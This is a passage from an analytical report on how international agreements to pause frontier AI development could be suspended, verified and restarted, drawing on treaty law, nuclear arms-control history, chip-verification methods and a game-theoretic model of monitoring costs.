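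The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a better arrangement for the fifth year. Its members had to meet after 25 years and decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not end it immediately. An AI agreement could set a conference date and keep the limits in force until the conference decided. Delegates would need a draft well before then, since a government that expected the cap to end would want to start building data centres at least a year ahead.

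### What treaty law allows

When a treaty leaves gaps, governments turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, although American officials accept many of its rules as customary law. The convention covers only binding treaties, so it would not apply to a summit declaration or to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

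Under article 54, a treaty can end, or a member can leave, either as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. A single party could therefore keep a development pause legally in force if the treaty had no end date and no rule for ending the pause. If a treaty has no provision for either ending or withdrawal, article 56 bars members from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A member that is allowed to leave must give at least twelve months' notice. Drafters who wanted Finke's four months instead would have to write that into the treaty.

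Under article 62, a government may rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. It may not rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke thinks the most likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But everyone who discusses an AI treaty today foresees this, so a court might well reject the argument. Courts rarely accept article 62 arguments anyway. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of the article to justify leaving a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams.

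The parties can also suspend the treaty itself, rather than just a meeting. They then stop carrying out their obligations for a time, but article 72 requires them to avoid anything that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation. That duty would be harder to meet for AI than for warships. A shipyard can stop work again when naval limits return, but governments cannot easily restore the earlier situation once a company has trained a far more capable model and others have copied its methods.

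These rules would rarely force a government to do anything. Many countries still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has built nuclear weapons anyway. The rules matter more before a government defies them, because they determine which government has to persuade the others when the parties disagree.

### Two longer plans

Two American non-profit organisations have published more ambitious proposals. Both concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at intellectual tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft text. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year story running to 2040, which its *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation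 rather than a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The parties, after a new body proposes conditions | A council that starts with the United States and China, both of which must agree | The United States and China, by bargaining, with some influence for others |
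| On what evidence | Conditions that the parties write during the pause | A record of success in safety research, expert consensus and controls on misuse | Safety arguments for each new level of AI, and research that everyone can read |
| If they disagree | The limits probably end after five years | The limits continue | No fixed rule |
| Timetable | Five years, perhaps seven | None, with a review every three years | A rising ceiling, a pause in the mid-2030s, superintelligence around 2040 |

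#### The Scher draft

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. The ban has no end date. It might end after researchers had succeeded for years at alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The draft also mentions strong controls on misuse and a global project under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues present all these as possibilities open to debate, so the draft gives officials no test to apply.

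An earlier version, *Article IV*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, let two-thirds of a council approve exceptions for specific activities. The later draft requires consensus for every active decision, and its council begins with only two member countries. The rule changed because no agreement would work without both countries, and it now gives each of them a veto over any restart. A technical body can adjust the thresholds in an emergency, but the adjustment lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

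Leaving is much harder than under Finke's plan. A country must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of AI chips. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the others may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

If the two governments stopped talking, the ban would stay in force and nobody could loosen it. The regular reviews would not help, because the same council has to convene them. Unchanged limits would also become less strict in effect as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the cap would produce a model that takes 243 (3^5) times as much computing power to train today. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers would have less computing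 power for experiments, and the draft restricts research partly to slow it. But Finke's cap has no such restriction, so its members might have to lower it just to keep AI at the same level of ability. A forum would therefore need to discuss tightening limits as well as loosening them.

#### Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes researchers on Plan A as saying that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its timetable in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, the United States and China let companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop raising it when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and set these systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, once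 they are sure of the results, they give trusted AI systems the final say over things such as nuclear weapons.

After the handover in 2040, AI systems would largely judge when to go further. Alexander writes that people should give them until 2100 if they want that long to be sure. In both of the other proposals, governments keep that decision. A government that doubted the alignment research would be unlikely to accept the systems' own advice on whether to continue, so the handover is the most important restart decision in the plan.

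Plan A avoids a longer pause on the grounds that it would probably collapse. Alexander points to New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. He also cites the project's estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret work easier over time. These reasons support having a schedule, though the estimate of a decade comes from a model of a situation nobody has observed.

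The scenario is much vaguer about how the two governments would settle a disagreement. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe but American regulators do not, and the two presidents shout and bargain until both countries ban it. The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. Under Plan A, each country could also destroy the other's computing capacity, so both would want to know what steps would come before that. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better.

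The reply is fair as a comparison with having no agreement, but it does not address the worry that governments would refuse to sign. That worry seems justified, because the US-China incident channel was slow to start even though defining an incident is a far smaller question than deciding which AI systems to allow.

### Permanent pauses and planned races

An open-ended pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. A government can always dispute whether experts have reached a consensus, and the country that gains most from the pause has a reason to do so. In 1982, for example, the International Whaling Commission decided to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero and promised a review by 1990. Its scientists later developed a method for calculating safe catches, but raising the limits takes a three-quarters majority, and many members had come to oppose whaling altogether.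 The ban is still in force. Many people welcome that, but the 1982 decision had given whaling countries reason to expect a different outcome, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Five years might greatly reduce the risk and still not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades, which leaders could shorten if the research went well. Others who favour a long halt add that a future council could judge the evidence better than anyone drafting conditions now. Both points are sensible, but they depend on the council still being able to reach decisions, which it may not be if two governments each have a veto. The whaling ban also gives some support to Alexander's fear of collapse, since it survived but lost one of the main countries it was meant to restrain.

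Fixed dates have the opposite problem. The Washington Naval Treaty paused battleship building for ten years, and a later treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937. AI companies could likewise buy chips, build data centres and collect training data during a pause, then start a huge training run on the first day it became legal. Finke accepts the objection and notes that the limits might have to cover such preparations too, which would make the limits harder to enforce. Even so, the naval powers built very few battleships for about 15 years, and an AI pause of that length would allow time for much of the research its supporters want.

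Raising the cap in small steps would probably reduce both dangers. A company gains less by preparing for a modest increase than for the end of all limits, and a cautious government can more easily accept a small step because it can see the results before the next one. The parties would still have to agree on each step, or on a rule that raises the cap automatically unless someone shows a good reason to stop.

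Finke also mentions limits that would need no condition for relaxing them. Governments could ban AI systems with particular abilities, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out serious cyberattacks alone, and allow all others. This would target dangerous abilities directly, while a cap on computing power does so only roughly. But inspectors can count chips, and nobody yet has a dependable way to measure a model's abilities if its developer wants to hide them.

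## How does verification affect whether talks resume and succeed?

Governments that had paused AI development would need to check on one another whether or not their diplomats were meeting. Verification can let governments maintain their restraint while talks are stopped, because each can see that its rival is not using the break to get ahead. It can also show whether the parties have met a condition for restarting talks. But talks also commonly break down over verification, because governments that agree on a limit often disagree about how much foreign inspection to allow.

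Two nuclear cases contain examples of all this. One began in 1958, and the other ended in February 2026.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. As Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the governments first sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect a secret test. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide whether a suspicious tremor needed an on-site inspection.

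The day after the experts finished, President Dwight Eisenhower stressed in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) that the Soviet scientists had agreed with the conclusions. He offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same, and to start negotiating a permanent ban on 31 October. All three countries rushed to carry out final tests before then, and the Soviet Union tested again after the talks had opened. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would still refrain from testing for the time being.

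New data then undermined the experts' agreement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, a record of a discussion among senior American officials in December 1959, notes that the estimate for underground tests was based largely on one explosion. Further American tests in October 1958 suggested that the system would perform worse than the experts had thought. A country might also muffle a large test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, estimated that digging one would cost $20 million to $50 million and questioned whether the Soviet Union would do it. Secretary of State Christian Herter saw an advantage in the uncertainty, because a government that did not know which tests would be detected might not risk any.

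Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a verification system without gaps. Burr and Montford add that the new data made nuclear tests seem harder to distinguish from earthquakes than they were, so the negotiators spent part of the moratorium arguing over an exaggerated problem.

The formal moratorium ran out on 31 December 1959. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. From then on, each government was restrained only by its own word, yet none of the three tested for another 20 months. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, had told the December meeting that there was no evidence of Soviet underground tests, but given the instruments of the time, that was fairly weak reassurance. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts nearly three years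 of restraint across two presidencies. Restraint can therefore last for a while without agreed inspections, at least when governments also worry about how the public would react to new tests.

### Twenty inspections or three

In the spring of 1960, the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would have covered. The leaders still had to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long that moratorium would last. They planned to meet in Paris in May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

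By August the United States was suggesting 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The American figure came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the tremors on Soviet territory that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If one of them was a secret test and inspectors chose at random, they would have a 20% chance of finding it with 20 inspections and a 3% chance with three. If there were five secret tests in a year, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67% with 20 inspections and 14% with three.

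The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it was resuming nuclear tests. It carried out more than 40 in two months. President John F. Kennedy said in his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that the Soviets had prepared for the tests in secret for many months. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also argued, on practical grounds, that a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for a test that might never take place.

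The 170 posts would not have prevented this, because instruments that detect explosions cannot detect preparations for them. The Soviet Union announced its decision to end the moratorium rather than testing in secret. Its delegate said that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that Moscow could not let it stay ahead. The unfinished treaty made the decision easier, but the motive was mostly military. An AI pause would have a similar weakness if inspectors watched only for large training runs while a government collected the chips and staff for one.

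### The partial treaty of 1963

Talks continued after both sides had resumed testing, and the gap over inspections narrowed. American officials lowered their demand to between eight and ten inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote that he accepted an American offer of two to four. The United States replied that it had never made that offer. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* explains that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten.

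At their closest, the two sides were perhaps two inspections a year apart. That small gap suggests they were really arguing about whether to admit inspectors at all. When the test-ban negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would no longer accept any inspections.

In 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators dropped underground tests from the test ban treaty and finished the text in ten days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could monitor the others from outside. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Although the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, it made underground testing routine, and both superpowers went on developing weapons. Negotiators did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996, after the Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades working on how to verify one.

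Governments that can't agree on inspections may still be able to limit activities they can observe without them. For AI, that might mean limiting the construction of very large data centres, which satellites can see, while leaving smaller or hidden projects unrestricted. Such a deal would be easier to reach than a full development pause, but it might push dangerous work into places that nobody monitors, much as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty pushed nuclear testing underground.

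### New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers, of which 700 could be deployed, according to *After New START* (2026). Inspectors visited bases to check what each side had declared, and the two governments notified each other of routine movements. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

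In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They began discussing a restart in mid-2021 but could not agree, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The United States declined to renew the joint pause in June 2022, which should have allowed inspections to resume. In August, however, Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, complaining that its inspectors could not get equal access to American sites. American officials replied that the Russians had visas and that their aircraft had usable routes (both positions are in the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). Travel was probably not Russia's main reason, since PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* describes the decision as a protest against American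 support for Ukraine.

The United States broke off talks on future arms control after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That September it said that the first step toward restarting them was to resume inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The condition was a reasonable test of whether Russia would keep an agreement it had already signed, but it also let Russia delay the talks by delaying inspections. In November Russia postponed the meeting where officials were to discuss a restart, and a deputy foreign minister said that arms control was not "immune" to world events, the Arms Control Association reported.

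Russia formally suspended New START inspections and data exchanges in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended because its only extension had been used in 2021. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year and that the United States never formally answered. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Washington wanted a new treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join negotiations. In November 2026 the three countries' leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian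 state outlet Sputnik, but that aim is too general for inspectors to check.

The treaty's inspection rules should not be blamed for this. Both countries had used them for nine years, and they were not the reason Washington gave for wanting a different treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before enforcement matters. New START fits that argument well, but the test ban talks fit it less well. In 1963 both leaders wanted an agreement, and the dispute over inspectors still kept them from securing the larger part of it.

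### Ways to check limits on AI development

For AI, inspectors would probably start with chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the available methods, assuming that a well-funded government was trying to cheat. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain, whereas developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

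| Method | What inspectors learn | What they can miss | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing power | How many AI chips a government says it has, and where | Anything the government leaves out | Possible at once, but weak without visits |
| Counting chips on site, with cameras afterwards | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Smuggled chips and undeclared sites | Possible at once if governments give access |
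| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | A chip whose secret key someone has extracted, so that it reports a false position | Needs new or modified chips with better security |
| Audits of data centres | Whether a site's records leave enough unexplained chip time for a banned training run | Disguised work, or a run split among many small sites | Important parts need years of research |
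| Limits on the connections between groups of chips | Whether the groups can answer users' questions but not train a model together | Training methods that need little communication | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | What staff know about almost any rule | Projects with few staff, or loyal or frightened ones | Possible at once, with a long record in other fields |

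In an audit, the data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded jobs and calculate whether the unexplained chip time would be enough to break the rules. If a site has 10,000 chips, it has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and if inspectors can explain 95% of them, 360,000 are unexplained. That might be harmless at one site, but not if fifty others have a similar number. Inspectors also have to rerun the jobs in a facility that both countries trust not to leak the code, which would be hard to arrange.

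Chip counts can also miss enough chips to matter. Plan A estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, but at that rate a country with two million chips could still hide 30,000. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together.

Checking a condition for restarting development would be harder still. If governments agreed to loosen a pause once AI models passed certain safety tests, inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company used. Some chips would help because they can run approved code in a sealed area that neither side can look into. Scher and Thiergart doubted that these chips could withstand an attack by a government, and they considered the safety tests immature.

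Scher and Thiergart still thought governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. However, most of the methods that are ready need foreign inspectors inside the building, while those that would protect a country's secrets mostly need more work. One exception might be a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip, which would confirm what the chip was doing without revealing the details. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

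### When inspection is itself a threat

Governments rarely agree to limit weapons, even though limits could save both sides a great deal of money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating alone doesn't explain this, because a government can always prove that it is keeping its word by letting inspectors go anywhere. It attributes the rarity of agreements to what else those inspectors would learn.

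Coe and Vaynman argue that a workable deal must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspectors' government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. No deal is possible when the least access that would deter cheating is more than the most access that is safe. They show with a mathematical model that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always find an acceptable deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

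By 1996 Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at presidential palaces and at the offices of a security service that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, so he had good reason to keep inspectors away even with no weapons to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the war of 2003.

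Governments also keep inspectors out to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the British navy opposed inspections because its stocks had run dangerously low and its safety depended on other countries not knowing. Khrushchev resisted inspectors for much the same reason, writing in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". By contrast, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors because nobody could build a battleship in secret.

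The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can find inspections that both sides will accept. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. In the second round, it asked for access to one production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type but could not reveal the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were objecting more out of embarrassment than out of concern for security.

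AI is a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's standards. Chips training a forbidden model look much like chips doing ordinary work, so inspectors would have to look closely. Data centres also hold secrets worth stealing, including finished models and perhaps military projects. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which governments want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. But private companies own many data centres, and inspections of civilian sites usually expose less than inspections of military bases. The best hope is probably a tool that, like the missile sensor, answers one question and reveals little else. Limits on the connections between chips come close to that, since inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

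The theory explains the missile talks and Iraq better than it explains New START. Russia had allowed American inspections for nine years before it barred them, and they had not become more revealing in that time. A government can also cite security when its real aim is to punish its rival or avoid the agreement altogether.

### How a response window shrinks

Inspectors are useful only if they find cheating early enough for someone to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to work out how much time inspectors have to do this and how long two rivals would keep paying for inspections.

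The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower gains quickly at first, then slows down because there is less left to copy, and takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

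In a simplified version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Its catch-up time in months is then ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion speed to the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. This equals the original lead multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u, which is about two if diffusion is 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the follower's speed to match them, so the 12 months is not a finding from data.

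If both countries pause, neither trains stronger models, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles only every year, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity it had on the first day and catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12.

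The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. Gan's main example sets the restart time at zero. The leader could easily miss that the window was shrinking during the pause, because the follower's known models would look as far behind as before. If inspectors could reliably find cheating within ten months, that would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

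### When monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth

Gan then gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats undetected, it gets 3.2 and the country that kept the pause gets 0.6. Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but without inspections each would do better by cheating.

If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race, with a payoff of 1.0 each. A cheating country therefore gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it isn't. Keeping the pause would give it 2.5, so cheating no longer has an advantage once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32% (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

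The chance that inspectors discover a secret programme depends on how good the monitoring is and how long the window lasts. If they would find it at an average rate of m discoveries a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32% when m is 0.383/w, so if the window is half as long, m must be twice as high to give the same chance.

Monitoring at a rate of m discoveries per month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since a country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, which is one discovery every 18 months on average. The shortest window in which this rate deters cheating is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterring cheating takes so much monitoring that each country would do better by racing.

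| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still carry out verification after that, but both governments would refuse to pay for it.

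That date would come later if both countries also carried out the same safety research and let inspectors confirm it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. The value of the pause would then rise from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window would fall to 5.44 months, and the date would move to month 25.5.

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. This calculation leaves out the matched safety research, so the two figures are not cumulative, although they appear one after the other in Gan's abstract. By month 31.8, so little of the pause remains that a cheat could not catch up before everyone was free to restart, so the date does not mark the point at which cooperation stops being worthwhile.

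### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of some values. Small changes to these values greatly change the result.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would choose the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
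| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader might cheat too, and a 12-month advance would be decisive | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

The last row matters for the United States and China, because an agreement becomes harder as rivals become more alike. A follower with equal computing power would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap. But even these two countries could start a pause if monitoring cost half as much.

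Gan also assumes that deterrence is enough, but politicians might disagree. When the chance of discovery is just high enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if both governments spent the full 1.5 on the first day, a cheat would have a 51% chance of success under the formula. The senators who wanted a test ban without gaps would have found those odds unacceptable. Gan's model also requires every finding to be true and public, whereas the test ban negotiators argued for years about what their instruments had recorded.

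The threat to restart must also be believable. It is in the main example, because the assumed dangers of a race are fairly mild. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project, under which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather fall behind than race. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, starting once safety research has made a race less deadly. With a much lower risk, the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

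Another assumption is that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, such as for cyberattacks.

Gan acknowledges that the monitoring costs include resources but not the exposure of secrets. Including that danger, which Coe and Vaynman describe, would make the dates earlier, perhaps as early as the first day. Including other omitted factors would make them later, since better technology could make monitoring cheaper and countries that expect to renew an agreement have more reason to keep it. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it holds whenever computing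 power keeps growing while the models stay the same.

### A five-year pause

Finke's proposed term and the pause in Plan A would each last five years. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worthwhile for less than a third of that time. Matched safety research extends that period to a little over two years, and cheaper monitoring extends it to more than two and a half.

The later years would be much harder. At Gan's rate of growth, computing power would increase about a thousandfold in five years, and research capacity 32-fold. Gan's formula gives a window of about 16 days by month 60 for two equal countries, if a 12-month advance is decisive. Growth that fast seems unlikely during a pause, because companies that cannot train stronger models have less reason to buy chips. But they would still want more chips to serve customers, so the window would probably keep shrinking.

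The most direct remedy would be to limit the number of chips as well as what companies do with them. In Gan's model the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a freeze on computing power would keep it at 12 months. Counting chips is also one of the checks inspectors could begin soonest. The freeze would be expensive because the same chips run AI products people already use. Better algorithms could also still shorten the window. Gan also suggests gentler terms, such as scheduling the restart earlier or tightening the deadline each year for detecting cheating.

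A forum would have to keep meeting to make adjustments like these. If the parties agreed on just enough monitoring for the first day and then stopped talking, the window would shorten within weeks and the monitoring would no longer deter anyone. If they instead agreed to the most monitoring that either would accept, the pause could survive a break in talks until month 18.9, though by Gan's figures the pause would then be worth no more to them than a race.

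## When should suspended talks resume?

Governments that suspend talks can tie the restart to a fixed date, to a condition that somebody must meet, or to an event such as a serious incident. Each method has brought negotiators back at least once and failed at least once.

### A date, a condition or an event

If members fix a date for talks to resume, nobody has to judge whether the moment is right, and no government looks weak by turning up. The biological weapons conference reconvened in 2002 on the day its members had chosen. But a date does not bring positions closer, and the delegates did not take up verification when they returned. Members can also let the date slip, as they did in the shipping talks.

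Governments set conditions for resuming talks to avoid meetings held for show, but this lets whoever can meet the condition decide whether talks resume. Russia had that control in 2022, when the United States would not discuss future arms control until inspections resumed. A condition about the agenda is easier to meet than one that requires a rival to reverse a policy. The Soviet Union tried both kinds in 1984, and its negotiators returned after only the agenda condition was met.

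An incident can get leaders to take up a subject they have ignored for years. Alarm over the Mythos model helped revive the US-China talks. On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international limits on AI, days after a cyberattack forced part of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he told MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools.

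Governments that wait for an incident to restart talks can't control when it happens, and they accept some harm first. Incidents can also end talks, as the U-2 flight did in 1960. The outcome may depend on whether a meeting is already scheduled. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner a few days before US Secretary of State George Shultz was due to meet the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Madrid. Shultz kept the appointment and used it to confront Gromyko, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV, Soviet Union, January 1983–March 1985*.

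The best arrangement is probably to set a deadline for restarting talks and let any party call an earlier meeting after a serious incident. Conditions for resuming could then affect what the parties discuss, but not whether they meet. The parties would still have to define "serious", which the United States and China have not done for their incident channel.

### What deadlines do to negotiators

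In laboratory experiments, a deadline mostly changes when people decide, though governments often hope it will force a decision. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports experiments in which pairs of people negotiated by computer message over how to divide lottery tickets within a time limit. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds, and some pairs ran out of time and got nothing.

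In *Time to Agree*, Pinfari (2011) compared 68 episodes of talks over territorial conflicts since the end of the Cold War. He rated the time pressure and other circumstances in each episode and looked for combinations associated with success. Time pressure was sometimes associated with broad agreements, but the durable settlements came where pressure was low or absent. Pressure seemed to do the most damage when talks covered many complicated issues, as talks on AI tend to.

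Mediators may set tight deadlines mainly in the worst conflicts, so this comparison cannot prove that haste made the agreements fragile. It is still a reason to set deadlines for small, well-prepared decisions, such as who answers an emergency line, rather than for a whole treaty.

### Ripeness

Deadlines help little if the parties don't yet want to settle. *Ripeness* (Zartman, 2000) sets out the best-known theory of when they do. A conflict is ripe for negotiation when both sides believe that they are stuck in a painful deadlock neither can escape by escalating, that a negotiated solution seems possible, and that the other side seems willing to look for one. Evidence of a deadlock matters only once leaders recognise it. A looming or recent catastrophe can help by acting as a deadline, but the theory doesn't require one. Ripeness is necessary for serious talks to begin, but it doesn't guarantee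 that they will begin or succeed.

El Salvador's civil war is one of Zartman's examples. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and fought their way into the capital, but could not topple the government. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, thought the offensive persuaded both sides that they could not win by force, because the rebels had failed to start a popular uprising and the country's elite had seen that the army could not protect them.

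Several scholars have called the theory circular. If analysts recognise a ripe moment only because talks followed it, ripeness explains nothing. Zartman replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness before anyone knows the outcome. For example, leaders may say that they can't win or can't bear the losses, and casualty figures may support what they say. Some ripe moments also pass without leading to talks, so ripeness and success are different things. Zartman concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come.

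This answers the logical objection. In practice, though, most of the witnesses Zartman quotes are mediators looking back on talks that worked, and people who have to judge at the time often disagree about whether the parties are ready. In June 1991 US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade and reported the same day that the parties in Yugoslavia did not yet feel enough danger for a serious dialogue. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the peace in Bosnia, called that "a crucial misreading".

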